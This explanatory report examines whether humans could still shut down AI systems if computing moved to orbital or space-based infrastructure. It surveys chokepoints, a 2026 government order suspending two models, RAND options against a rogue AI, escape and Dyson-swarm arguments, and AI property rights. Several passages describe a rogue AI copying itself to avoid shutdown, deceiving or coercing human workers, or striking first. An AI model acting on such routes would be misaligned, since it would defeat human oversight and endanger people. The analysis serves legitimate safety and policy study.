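# Off-world computing and energy, and whether humans could still shut AI down

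## How humans can turn AI off today

Off-world computing means running computers in Earth orbit, on the Moon or farther out, using power they collect there. SpaceX, Google and several startups are working on orbital data centers, which are solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips, as Christenson reported in *Inside the race to build AI data centers in space* (2026). Orbit is appealing partly because it offers constant sunlight and has no neighbors who might object to construction. Someone can unplug an AI system that misbehaves on Earth, but Christenson worried about what would happen if the system ran on solar panels in orbit and still had access to computers on the ground.

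Whether humans can shut AI down matters most for AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. For now, such a system has a reason to tolerate people, because they keep its machines running and can turn them off. That reason might disappear if AI ran on industry in space that maintained and expanded itself without human help. How much would change depends partly on how much power humans have over AI today.

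Shutdown leverage is the influence humans have over an AI system because they can stop it or credibly threaten to. A threat is credible when its target believes that whoever makes it is able to carry it out and willing to bear the consequences. If a government could stop an AI only by blacking out its own country, the AI might reasonably doubt that the government would do it.

### What a large AI system runs on

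An AI model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training the model on data. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A model with many users needs many of these chips, housed in warehouse-sized data centers.

Few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the lithography machines TSMC uses. The research group AI Impacts counts this supply chain among the most complicated in history. Each step has only a few key players, and other organizations have struggled to copy them because much of the know-how is held by engineers who learned it on the job. An input that AI needs and few suppliers control is called a chokepoint.

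A data center gets its electricity from the public grid or, at some sites, from power plants that its operator owns, and it has batteries and diesel generators for outages. Pumps, fans and chillers remove heat, often using water from the local utility. If they stop, the chips overheat and shut down within minutes. Telecom companies and the big technology firms own the fiber-optic cables that connect the building to its users. Technicians replace failed power supplies and network cards, and the chips wear out too. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years.

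No single party controls all of this. The developer holds the weights but often rents the machines. For example, Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and also supplies its computing power. Every data center on land is in some country's territory, within reach of its police.

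### Four ways to stop it

The least drastic way to turn off an AI is to order its operator to do it. A developer's staff can withdraw a model in minutes if their managers tell them to, and a court or government with authority over the company can require this. The order takes effect only as quickly as the company obeys, and it fails if the company refuses or has lost control of the model.

Other parties can cut a model's power or network connection without the developer's cooperation. The owner of the building can switch off the racks, which stops the model at once. A utility can disconnect the site from outside, though generators may then keep it running for a day or more, until the fuel runs out. Cutting the network cables immediately cuts the model off from users and outside systems but leaves the machines running. Landlords, utilities and telecom carriers can each take some of these steps,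 and governments can often compel them to.

Halting the supply of chips would work far more slowly. Installed chips would keep running, so by AI Impacts' figure a data center without replacements would decline over five to seven years, though growth would stall as soon as stocks ran out. A handful of companies control the supply, along with the governments of the countries where they operate, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The US Commerce Department has already blocked sales of advanced chips to China.

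Humans can also turn AI off by force. Police or soldiers can seize a data center within hours if they are nearby, and a missile can wreck one sooner. Only states can lawfully use such force, and a strike on another state's territory risks war.

### The order of June 12, 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models, for every foreign national anywhere, including its own staff. The letter cited national security. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a review by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent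 it sets*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the action as the recall of a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users.

The legal tool was an export control. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public comment period that new rules normally need. Rozenshtein called the practical effect "a global kill switch" and noted that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

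Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it made a working cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

Commerce first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, DW reported, and then lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1, Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, and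 Spencer Fane's lawyers found no defined criteria for when it might do so.

On June 26 OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had issued an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that licensing had arrived anyway. He objected largely to the president's control over releases, because without public rules a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. By October the administration had still not published its framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026) listed which models it covers among the unknowns.

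A government department took two leading models offline worldwide in one evening, but this was an easy test of shutdown leverage because Anthropic obeyed and the dispute was between people. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and its other models kept running. It is also unclear whether the law supported so broad an order. Rozenshtein noted that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, called the question unsettled. Anthropic complied before any court had ruled on it. A less cooperative operator might have spent those 18 days fighting the order in court with the models still online.

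A developer might also be willing to obey a shutdown order but unable to. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The office of one sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, shared the news in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The office also released a statement from a supporter, who said that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down the systems they build.

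### What would happen to an AI that killed everyone

People also have power over AI because of the work they do for it every day. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argued that if everyone died at once, the AI would lose too.

Power plants need people to run them and to make replacement parts, in factories that also need electricity and parts. If everyone died today, the grid would fail, data centers would lose power, and no one would make GPUs to replace those that wore out. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed all humans would also destroy itself.

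AI Impacts grants that a sufficiently clever AI might work out how to do all this for itself. But its future would then depend on skills it had never tried, and even robots with hands as good as human ones would still have to learn the trades. The AI could practice first, though people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would catch one lying about its goals. It could also try to coerce or persuade the workers who have the skills, but there are many of them, spread all over the world.

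The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. AI Impacts is unsure that a powerful AI would have such goals. An AI without them might have no reason to avoid being shut down, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

A commenter on the post objected that it overstated the obstacles because it didn't consider how an AI would try to solve them, and so missed some obvious partial remedies. The objection seems fair, since an AI that had stockpiled chips and secured a few power plants could get by for years on much less than the whole world economy. The post's argument is good evidence that killing everyone suddenly would be a mistake for today's AI, but it applies less to an AI that takes its time.

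In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described the point at which this protection would end. Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra judged that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities for this. Even AI systems with those abilities would need the machines to be in place, and an AI that could run a power plant still depends on people as long as people run the power plants. People disagree sharply about how soon machines could do the whole job, on Earth or in space.

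AI's dependence on humans does not automatically put humans in charge. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for key physical work. Humans can use that dependence as leverage only if the people who run the grid and the factories are able to stop work and know that they should. If an AI had deceived or frightened them, they would keep supplying it with electricity.

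### Where the power runs out

Turning off a data center stops only the copies of an AI running inside it. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once, Vox noted, and a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to whatever servers it could reach. People have already copied some models themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them, as Khawam explained in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Khawam thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints, but it wouldn't be obvious whom to send a letter like the one Anthropic received.

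*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines three measures that the United States might conceivably take, alone and at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world. The first is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. The second is to shut down the global internet. The third is to release specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

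Vermeer found none of them reliable. The effect of a pulse on real equipment is very hard to predict, the damage to people's own power supply would be enormous, and other nuclear states could mistake the pulse for an attack. The internet has few central points of failure, so shutting it down would probably require many governments and companies to agree quickly, and even then it would only hinder or contain the AI. The hunting programs remain speculative and could get out of control themselves. Vermeer advised planning and coordinating before any crisis, and above all preventing one.

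Vermeer deliberately chose a hard scenario, in which the AI could already function without human maintainers. That is well beyond the systems that AI Impacts had in mind. The paper also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to individual data centers, and attempts to deter or coerce the AI. It therefore examines whether humans could defeat a rogue AI everywhere at once. The threat of shutdown can give humans leverage even if they couldn't do that, because an AI that stands to lose half its computers has a reason to bargain.

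Vermeer thought that if authorities could identify specific targets, they would probably do better to choose something narrower, perhaps cutting power to a cluster of data centers or to a region. But the grid that feeds a data center usually feeds hospitals and water pumps as well, and a wider blackout harms more people. That harm makes the threat of a shutdown less credible. Withdrawing two models for 18 days inconvenienced Anthropic's customers, and the government went ahead with it. An AI with even a basic understanding of politics would expect much more hesitation over a national blackout, and might act on that expectation.

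Governments would also have to agree on what they were facing. In one scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series of crisis exercises, participants played the US president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that suspects a rival's spies of the attack will not give that rival a list of its data centers, and one that profits from the AI may prefer to doubt that the AI is to blame. If even one government with enough chips refused to cooperate, the system could keep running.

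### How far away "space" is

All these methods assume that people can reach the machines, or somebody who can. Off-world computers might be close by or extremely far away, and the distance affects how quickly anyone could send a command, a repair crew or a weapon.

| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way signal delay | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | Up to about 2,000 km | Under 0.01 seconds, on a direct link | Minutes to reach orbit; hours to days to meet a particular satellite |
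| The Moon | About 384,000 km on average | About 1.3 seconds | Three to five days on a direct flight |
| Deep space (Mars as the example) | About 55 million to 400 million km | About 3 to 22 minutes | Roughly six to ten months |

A satellite in low Earth orbit, 500 kilometers up, is about as far from the ground as Edinburgh is from London. The Moon is several hundred times farther away, but operators on Earth can still steer a machine there, with a noticeable delay after every command. International radio regulations define deep space as starting two million kilometers from Earth, and most of it is much farther away. When Mars is at its farthest, an operator who sends a command there waits about 45 minutes for the acknowledgment. Spacecraft can set out for Mars on an efficient route only about once every 26 months.

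## Five views of what moving AI into space would change

Distance alone does not put a computer out of human control. Several writers fear that distance would do so if the computer also had its own power supply and machines to maintain it. Their reasoning, the escape argument, has five steps:

1. Humans can stop AI today because it depends on chokepoints, such as grid power and advanced chips, that people control.
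2. Infrastructure in space could run AI without those chokepoints.
3. Humans could not reach or destroy that infrastructure at a cost they would bear.
4. The threat of shutdown would therefore lapse.
5. Bargaining power would pass to the AI.

The opening claim describes the present and mostly holds, although people don't always use the power that AI's dependence gives them. Whether machines in space could do without Earth is an engineering question about rockets, robots and chip factories. Destroying those machines is partly an engineering problem, because a weapon has to reach them, and partly a question of politics and strategy, because people have to decide how much damage they would accept in order to use it. The last two steps are entirely about strategy, because they depend on what the AI expects humans to do and on what each side can offer or take from the other.

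The argument also has gaps. An AI with only a tenth of its computers in orbit would still lose nine-tenths of its capacity in a complete shutdown on the ground. The threat of a shutdown would stop giving people leverage only when the machines in space could do nearly everything the AI wanted. Threats are also only one source of bargaining power, and people who couldn't turn an AI off might still have something it wanted to buy.

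Who loses control also matters. A company that moved its computers into orbit might escape its government's authority while still being able to shut its AI down. Most of humanity would then have lost its say over the AI, even though the AI had not escaped human control.

### The escape argument, near Earth and around the Sun

The escape argument has a modest version about satellites in Earth orbit and a much stronger one about industry around the Sun. *Escape Velocity*, by Leicht, makes the fullest recent case for worrying about orbital data centers. Governments can tax or threaten a large building that needs electricity much more easily than they can software. Leicht calls data centers "a rare anchor" that keeps AI within reach of public policy and protest. Any county or state that hosts one has some influence over its owner. Leicht thinks other sources of influence are weakening as AI developers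 rely on fewer customers and hand more of their research to AI agents.

Leicht accepted that American law would still cover satellites that American companies launched from American soil, but he thought it would be hard to enforce, because troops can't enter a satellite and no utility can cut off its power. If an AI in orbit stopped responding to people, or the company running it stopped obeying the government, officials could try to shoot down their own country's satellites or hope that the company would still obey court orders. Leicht didn't expect ground stations to give officials lasting control either, because an operator who lost one could switch to another.

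The JURIST commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) went further and called orbital processors "Legal Ghost Ships" that no audit or subpoena could reach. That overstates the problem if Leicht is right that the law still applies and is only harder to enforce.

Protesters would lose influence as well. People who live near a construction project on Earth can oppose it locally. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, an essay otherwise skeptical that the plans are feasible, raises the possibility that data centers in space could avoid local politics. Leicht thought an AI company would worry much less about opponents whose only recourse was to persuade the US Senate.

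But in Leicht's own account, people on Earth still keep a good deal of control. Satellites wear out, and their owners can replace them only by launching more, so launch sites would become a new chokepoint. Power over AI would shift toward the federal agencies that license launches and radio links, and toward a few places such as Starbase, the Texas company town where SpaceX builds and launches its largest rockets. Starbase's mayor is a SpaceX executive. Christenson reported that SpaceX agreed to buy Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, a deal that brings rockets, satellites and AI models under one owner.

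Other countries would lose bargaining power. Leicht had been advising middle powers to host data centers for American companies and to demand guaranteed access to AI in return. A company that could put its data centers in orbit would have less reason to agree.

Leicht therefore wanted governments to require a remote kill switch before anyone launched enough computing power to be dangerous. The most cautious design would turn satellites off automatically if they lost contact with the ground. This would preserve the threat of shutdown but also give enormous power to whoever held the switch.

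Orbital data centers that need constant launches from Earth don't satisfy the escape argument's requirement that AI run without chokepoints, but their builders have larger ambitions. In *Elon Musk*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk said that within 36 months space would be the cheapest place to put AI. He also predicted that within five years his companies would launch more AI capacity every year than the total then running on Earth. Rocket fuel would become a problem at about a terawatt of new capacity a year, roughly twice the average US electricity use. After that, Musk would launch satellites from the Moon with a mass driver, a kind of electromagnetic catapult, and perhaps reach a thousand times that rate.

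A catapult on the Moon would be of little use unless factories there made something to launch. The strongest version of the escape argument is about industry of that kind.

Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, set out that version in a post called *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*. Stone identified three opportunities for a single party to seize permanent control of civilization's future. The first is to dominate Earth, using AI or machines that copy themselves. The second is to dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The third is to reach other stars before anyone else. Stone thought the first stage might determine about 70 percent of the outcome and the second about 30 percent, leaving almost nothing for the third.

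The swarm matters so much because it could collect far more sunlight than reaches Earth. Musk told Patel that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. If so, a swarm that caught a thousandth of that energy would collect two million times as much as Earth receives.

In Stone's scenario, machines mine asteroids and turn the material into solar collectors, which power more mining, so the work starts slowly and ends very fast. Stone drew on a 2013 paper in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described a plan to take Mercury apart for materials. In their plan, mining lasts 31 years, and 99 percent of the material comes out in the last four.

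Growth like this makes it expensive to start late. If a swarm doubles in size every *T* months, a rival who starts *D* months behind must begin with 2^(*D*/*T*) times the leader's original investment to catch up. Stone estimated that the collecting area would grow about 80-fold in the first four years of this loop, which implies a doubling time of seven to eight months. If a country or company began with $500 million, a rival who started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The rival might not be able to build and launch that many collectors at any price.

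Rivals might also fail to notice the project. The collectors could be about a millimeter thick and nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on, and their owner could disguise the work as asteroid mining. Stone gave this secrecy only about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long. One reader of the post doubted that anyone could do the work discreetly, because developing the first self-copying factory in deep space would take a larger research effort than the Apollo program.

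Stone wrote in a later comment that "all the economic might of Earth cannot compete with a Dyson swarm." The swarm's owner could turn some of that energy into weapons, perhaps lasers or high-speed projectiles. People who hoped to shut down an AI that owned a swarm would be in a much worse position than the one Leicht described, because besides having no switch, they would be by far the weaker side in any fight. But a mining company or a government with a swarm could dominate everyone else in the same way, so Stone's warning isn't specific to AI systems.

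Stone expected the struggle for position to begin well before anyone built a swarm. When AI began to speed up technology, whoever already held the best asteroids, the lunar poles, the propellant depots and the launch capacity would have an advantage that might be impossible to undo. Later AI systems would also inherit whatever rules for sharing space resources existed by then.

Stone qualified the claim about Earth's weakness in a footnote, writing that a superintelligence on Earth, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might still defeat a less intelligent AI that controlled a swarm. That is a large concession, because it means having the most energy doesn't guarantee victory.

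The engineering is also largely unexamined. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people who predict Dyson swarms soon after advanced AI almost never estimate how hard the swarms would be to build. Stone expected construction to begin between 2035 and 2060 and to take 20 to 60 years. The estimate of how long it would take came mostly from a model Stone had not published, and Stone asked readers to treat it as a subjective opinion. The post makes a good case that an early lead would matter if machines could copy themselves in space, but it gives much weaker reasons to think they soon will.

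### Easier to see and easier to destroy

In Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse nearly reversed the escape argument. An AI model would be harder to steal from an orbital data center, because there are no staff to bribe and no ports to plug into. But the satellites would be "unusually easy to observe and destroy", because they travel in the open along paths that other countries can track, whereas a data center on Earth can sit inside a bunker. They would also depend on commands from stations and control centers on the ground, which Parrack and Moorhouse considered the weakest part of the satellites' security.

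On this view, humans could no longer unplug an AI that moved to orbit, but they could still destroy it.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, made a similar point about war. Armed forces already rely on satellites to communicate, navigate and choose targets, so in a crisis their enemies may try to jam, hack or blind those satellites. Data centers in orbit would be at risk too. The institute worried that somebody would attack too readily or mistake a malfunction for an attack, and to prevent this it wanted direct lines of communication between governments and satellite operators. It was writing about conflict between states, but a state that can disable an enemy's satellites could presumably also disable those running a dangerous AI.

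Both sources give good reasons to think that AI in Earth orbit would be within reach of an attack, but they do less to show that an attack would be worthwhile. The Lowy Institute warned that debris from one attack could endanger unrelated satellites for years, and Parrack and Moorhouse thought the defender of a whole constellation might have the advantage. A government might hesitate to destroy ten thousand satellites even if it would readily destroy one.

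Leicht agreed that satellites are exposed and hard to defend, but found this only partly reassuring. If few countries could get to space, most could not stop a reckless AI project there. Leicht tentatively suggested that those countries build many anti-satellite weapons to make their threats believable, but admitted that such weapons are imprecise and could make orbit unusable for everyone.

We can learn little from this about computers farther away. A satellite 500 kilometers up passes over any attackers several times a day, but Stone's solar collectors would orbit the Sun. A weapon might take months to reach them, and the people aiming it might not know where the collectors are.

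### Losing control on the ground first

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at Forethought, had a different objection to Stone's post. He guessed that someone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overrule everyone else in the world, before space made much difference, because the economy on Earth can still grow by so many orders of magnitude. He allowed that this guess might be wrong.

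It rests on the idea that growth could become super-exponential, with larger economies growing faster than smaller ones. Suppose one party controls 60 percent of the world economy and everyone else controls the other 40 percent. If both sides grow by 5 percent a year, the split stays the same. But if the larger side grows by 6 percent and the smaller by 4 percent, the larger side's share rises, which increases its growth advantage further. Davidson had argued in an earlier post that a party that started with more than half of the world's resources and refused to trade could take a growing share of world output this way.

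Sunlight alone leaves plenty of room for such growth, since Earth receives several thousand times as much power from the Sun as people use.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for detailed forecasts of AI progress, questioned Stone's dates for the swarm and doubted that space deserved separate treatment. If machines could build copies of themselves on asteroids, they could presumably do it on Earth too, and everyone with the technology would race to expand. If a colony doubled every month, a party that started a year late would be behind by a factor of about 4,000. Kokotajlo expected no such gap between rivals who all had the technology, because a delay would put them so far behind that none of them would wait.

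Davidson and Kokotajlo's reasoning about who would prevail also has consequences for shutdown, though they didn't mention off switches. Machines that could sustain a boom on Earth would already be running the mines, power plants and chip factories that need people today. Workers could no longer stop an AI by going on strike, and export controls would do little to an AI that made its own chips. The main option left would be force against whoever controlled most of the world's industry. All of this could happen with every chip still on the ground, so regulating satellites would not prevent it.

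In response to the objection, Stone acknowledged that competition in space might hardly matter. But growth on Earth would eventually run into limits, and a country that was falling behind could switch to space and overtake the leader. The first to arrive might also be able to keep everyone else out. The disagreement is over whether somebody would win on Earth before those limits mattered. Neither side has much evidence, and Stone presented the question as unsettled.

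### Machines that still need people

Stone and Davidson assume that machines will be able to run an economy by themselves. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, doubts it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra debated when AI would become self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years.

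They were talking about industry on Earth. Lee expected companies to build specialized machines that did 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire people for the rest, because that would usually be cheaper than building a robot that could do everything. The remaining work would be spread across the world. If a factory needed material from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine to do whatever the machines couldn't. Lee thought an AI society would need far more than a few thousand human workers, probably tens of millions.

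If that is right, an AI in orbit would be much less independent than it seems, because it would still need people to make and launch its replacement chips. It could ignore their demands while its existing satellites kept working, but it would gradually lose computing capacity as they failed.

Cotra answered that humans could lose their leverage long before machines could do every job. She guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. An AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might coerce them or find enough willing helpers. This makes Lee's forecast less reassuring, because Lee could be right about full independence and we still wouldn't know when the number of essential workers would become dangerously small.

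Lee accepted part of this. He thought an AI might in theory be able to run a society a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces. He hoped people wouldn't tolerate it.

Space should strengthen Lee's position. If one percent of a factory's work needs a person, its operators can hire one on Earth, but on an asteroid they would have to bring that person along and keep them alive, or automate the last one percent as well.

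### Trade in place of threats

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the ability to shut AI down, which everyone so far has seen as a form of protection, also creates danger. Under current law an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to turn it off or retrain it if their goals differ. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. They described the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking even though both would be better off at peace.

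They didn't think harsher penalties would help much, since an AI that already expects people to turn it off has little more to lose. Giving AI a legal right to stay switched on wouldn't be enough either, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honor it as AI systems grew more capable.

Salib and Goldstein proposed letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI might supply a cure for a disease in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would benefit both sides. They argued that, over many such deals, continued trade would become worth more to each side than winning a war.

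In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan summarized a future in which AI systems did almost all the work and humans lived on income from land and companies they owned. The AI systems would have joined the human property system decades earlier, when they still needed to work with people. Patel has also argued for giving AI a stake in human institutions, comparing this to taxpayers supporting the elderly. He thought AI systems that left the human economy would lose out to those that stayed. One reader objected that taxpayers accept the burden because they expect to grow old themselves, which an AI does not.

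If these writers are right, losing the off switch needn't be a disaster, and relying on it was never safe. But their solution has a similar weak point to the others. Salib and Goldstein assumed that humans would have something valuable to offer. They argued this could stay true for longer than many expect, because even an AI that was better than humans at every task might prefer to pay people for some tasks and spend its own time on more valuable ones. An industry in space that needed nothing from Earth would severely test that assumption, because the AI that owned it would have no need to fear people and might have little reason to trade with them.

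Assadi's scenario depends less on human labor, since the humans in it live on what they own. They would still need someone to enforce their ownership, and a court on Earth couldn't easily seize the assets of an AI that had stopped recognizing the court's authority.

### Where the views part

The four views that compete with the escape argument also differ from one another. Davidson's objection matters only if machines can take over industry on Earth, which Lee expects to take decades if it happens at all. Both could be right about different periods. People could remain essential for the next 20 years and lose control on Earth some time after that.

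They also differ on what would make people safer. Forethought reports that satellites are easy to destroy, which should reassure anyone who thinks threats make people safer. But by Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, the same fact could give an AI in orbit another reason to strike first.

| Question | Kind | What the escape argument needs | Competing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can computers in space do without launches and parts from Earth? | Engineering | Yes | Leicht: launch sites would become the new chokepoint |
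| Can machines run a whole industry without people? | Engineering | Yes | Lee: probably not for decades, and perhaps never. Cotra: more likely than not within ten years |
| Could humans reach and disable AI in space? | Engineering | No | Forethought and the Lowy Institute: satellites in Earth orbit are exposed to attack |
| Would they accept the cost of doing so? | Strategy | No | Leicht: more countries may need weapons that make the threat believable |
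| Would control slip away in space before it did on Earth? | Both | Yes, if space is to make the difference | Davidson and Kokotajlo: growth on Earth may settle the matter first. Stone: a party that was behind on Earth could still win in space |
| Does the side with the most energy win? | Strategy | Yes, in the Dyson swarm version | Stone's own caveat: a more intelligent AI on Earth might beat a swarm |
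| Does peace depend on the threat of shutdown? | Strategy | Largely | Salib and Goldstein, Assadi and Patel: trade and legal rights offer a better basis |

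## What orbital data centers still need from Earth

The escape argument only works if computers in space can run without launches or parts from Earth, and nobody has built any that can. The AI chips in orbit at the end of 2026 are part of a handful of tests, and the largest plans for more depend on Nvidia's chips and on SpaceX's Starship, a rocket that has reached orbit only twice. People could therefore eventually shut down an AI in orbit by refusing to launch replacements. How much power this gives them depends on how long the satellites would last without replacements.

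### What is in orbit and what comes next

In 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 GPU. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3, according to Forethought. Google sent its own AI chips into orbit around the start of October 2026, as Barrett reported in *Could AI data centers run in space?* (2026). Its longer-term plan, Project Suncatcher, is to fly satellites carrying those chips in tight formation.

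SpaceX plans a much bigger project, a satellite constellation called Starmind that would begin with its first design, AI1. Each AI1 satellite would have about 150 kilowatts of power, so matching a one-gigawatt data center on the ground would take nearly 7,000 of them. On November 25, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorized up to a million Starmind satellites. Each would be 70 to 75 meters long, about the length of a Boeing 747, according to Szondy in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026).

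In August 2026 Nvidia announced that the first Starmind satellite would carry a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that it sells to data centers on Earth. On December 1 it presented that version, Kyber Galaxy, which it is designing with SpaceX. Kyber Galaxy fits the 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the usual room, and SpaceX plans to launch it in 2027, as Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (2026). Tangermann, in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* (2026), doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because Nvidia's shares had been falling for weeks, and thought it was unclear whether the plan made financial sense.

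### Power and heat

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, can get solar power almost all the time, so it needs little battery storage. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth.

Radiation wears the panels out, though. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells, the kind SpaceX uses on its Starlink internet satellites, lose 8 percent of their output each year. After five years they would produce 66 percent (0.92⁵) of their original output. To still have enough power then, the builder has to launch about 1.5 times the panel area the chips need at the start. A satellite with arrays like those on the newest Starlink design would need roughly 1,200 square meters of panels, weighing about 2.6 tonnes, to supply its chips with 150 kilowatts for all five years.

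Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. There is no air in orbit to carry the heat away, so the satellite pumps liquid past the chips and out to large flat panels, which radiate the heat as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that each square meter of surface emits:

*P* = *εσT*⁴

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power), and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. Forethought calculated the cooling from a panel at 20°C (293 kelvins) coated in white paint with an *ε* of 0.92. Its two faces together emit about 770 watts per square meter of panel. The panel also absorbs about 137 watts per square meter from sunlight and the Earth's heat, which leaves 633 watts of cooling.

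At that rate, 150 kilowatts would require about 240 square meters of radiator, a fifth of the area of the solar panels. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so running the radiator at 40°C raises the useful cooling to 866 watts per square meter and reduces the area to about 175 square meters. The chips limit how hot the radiator can run, because they slow down at around 85°C and the coolant has to be well below that.

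The radiators' weight is more uncertain than their area. Those on the International Space Station, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a 150-kilowatt satellite would need more than 11 tonnes of them. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels weighing less than one tonne could do the same job. NASA has tested panels of this kind on the ground, but nobody has flown them at the necessary size. Some pessimists expect radiators to make up 60 percent of a satellite's mass. Forethought argues that even then, cooling would make the project more expensive but not impossible.

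If this engineering works, a satellite won't need grid power or cooling water, two things that people can cut off on Earth. It will still depend on Earth for hardware and, to a lesser extent, for data.

### Why orbit suits running a model better than training one

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing to the FCC, says that Starmind satellites will communicate almost entirely by laser, both with one another and with the Starlink network, which carries traffic to and from the ground. Radio would be a backup. David's *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (2026) lists emergency commands among the permitted uses of radio.

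Commercial lasers between satellites carry about 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, according to Forethought. That is slow by data center standards but plenty for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Each request is separate, and a satellite with 72 GPUs can hold a large model by itself, so only the question and the answer have to travel. The trip to low orbit and back adds a few milliseconds.

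When a large model is trained, thousands of GPUs work on the same set of weights. After every step, they have to combine their corrections to the weights before any of them can continue. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of corrections is about two terabytes at two bytes per number. A link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds to send that much, so over a run of 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take six months. Engineers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, but a ground data center has far faster connections.

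Google hopes to reach one or two terabits per second by flying its satellites a kilometer or less apart, which would cut the 160 seconds to between 8 and 16. The satellites would then have to hold a dense formation and aim their lasers very precisely. Starcloud wants to attach computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a single large station and connect them by cable, but nobody has assembled anything like that in space.

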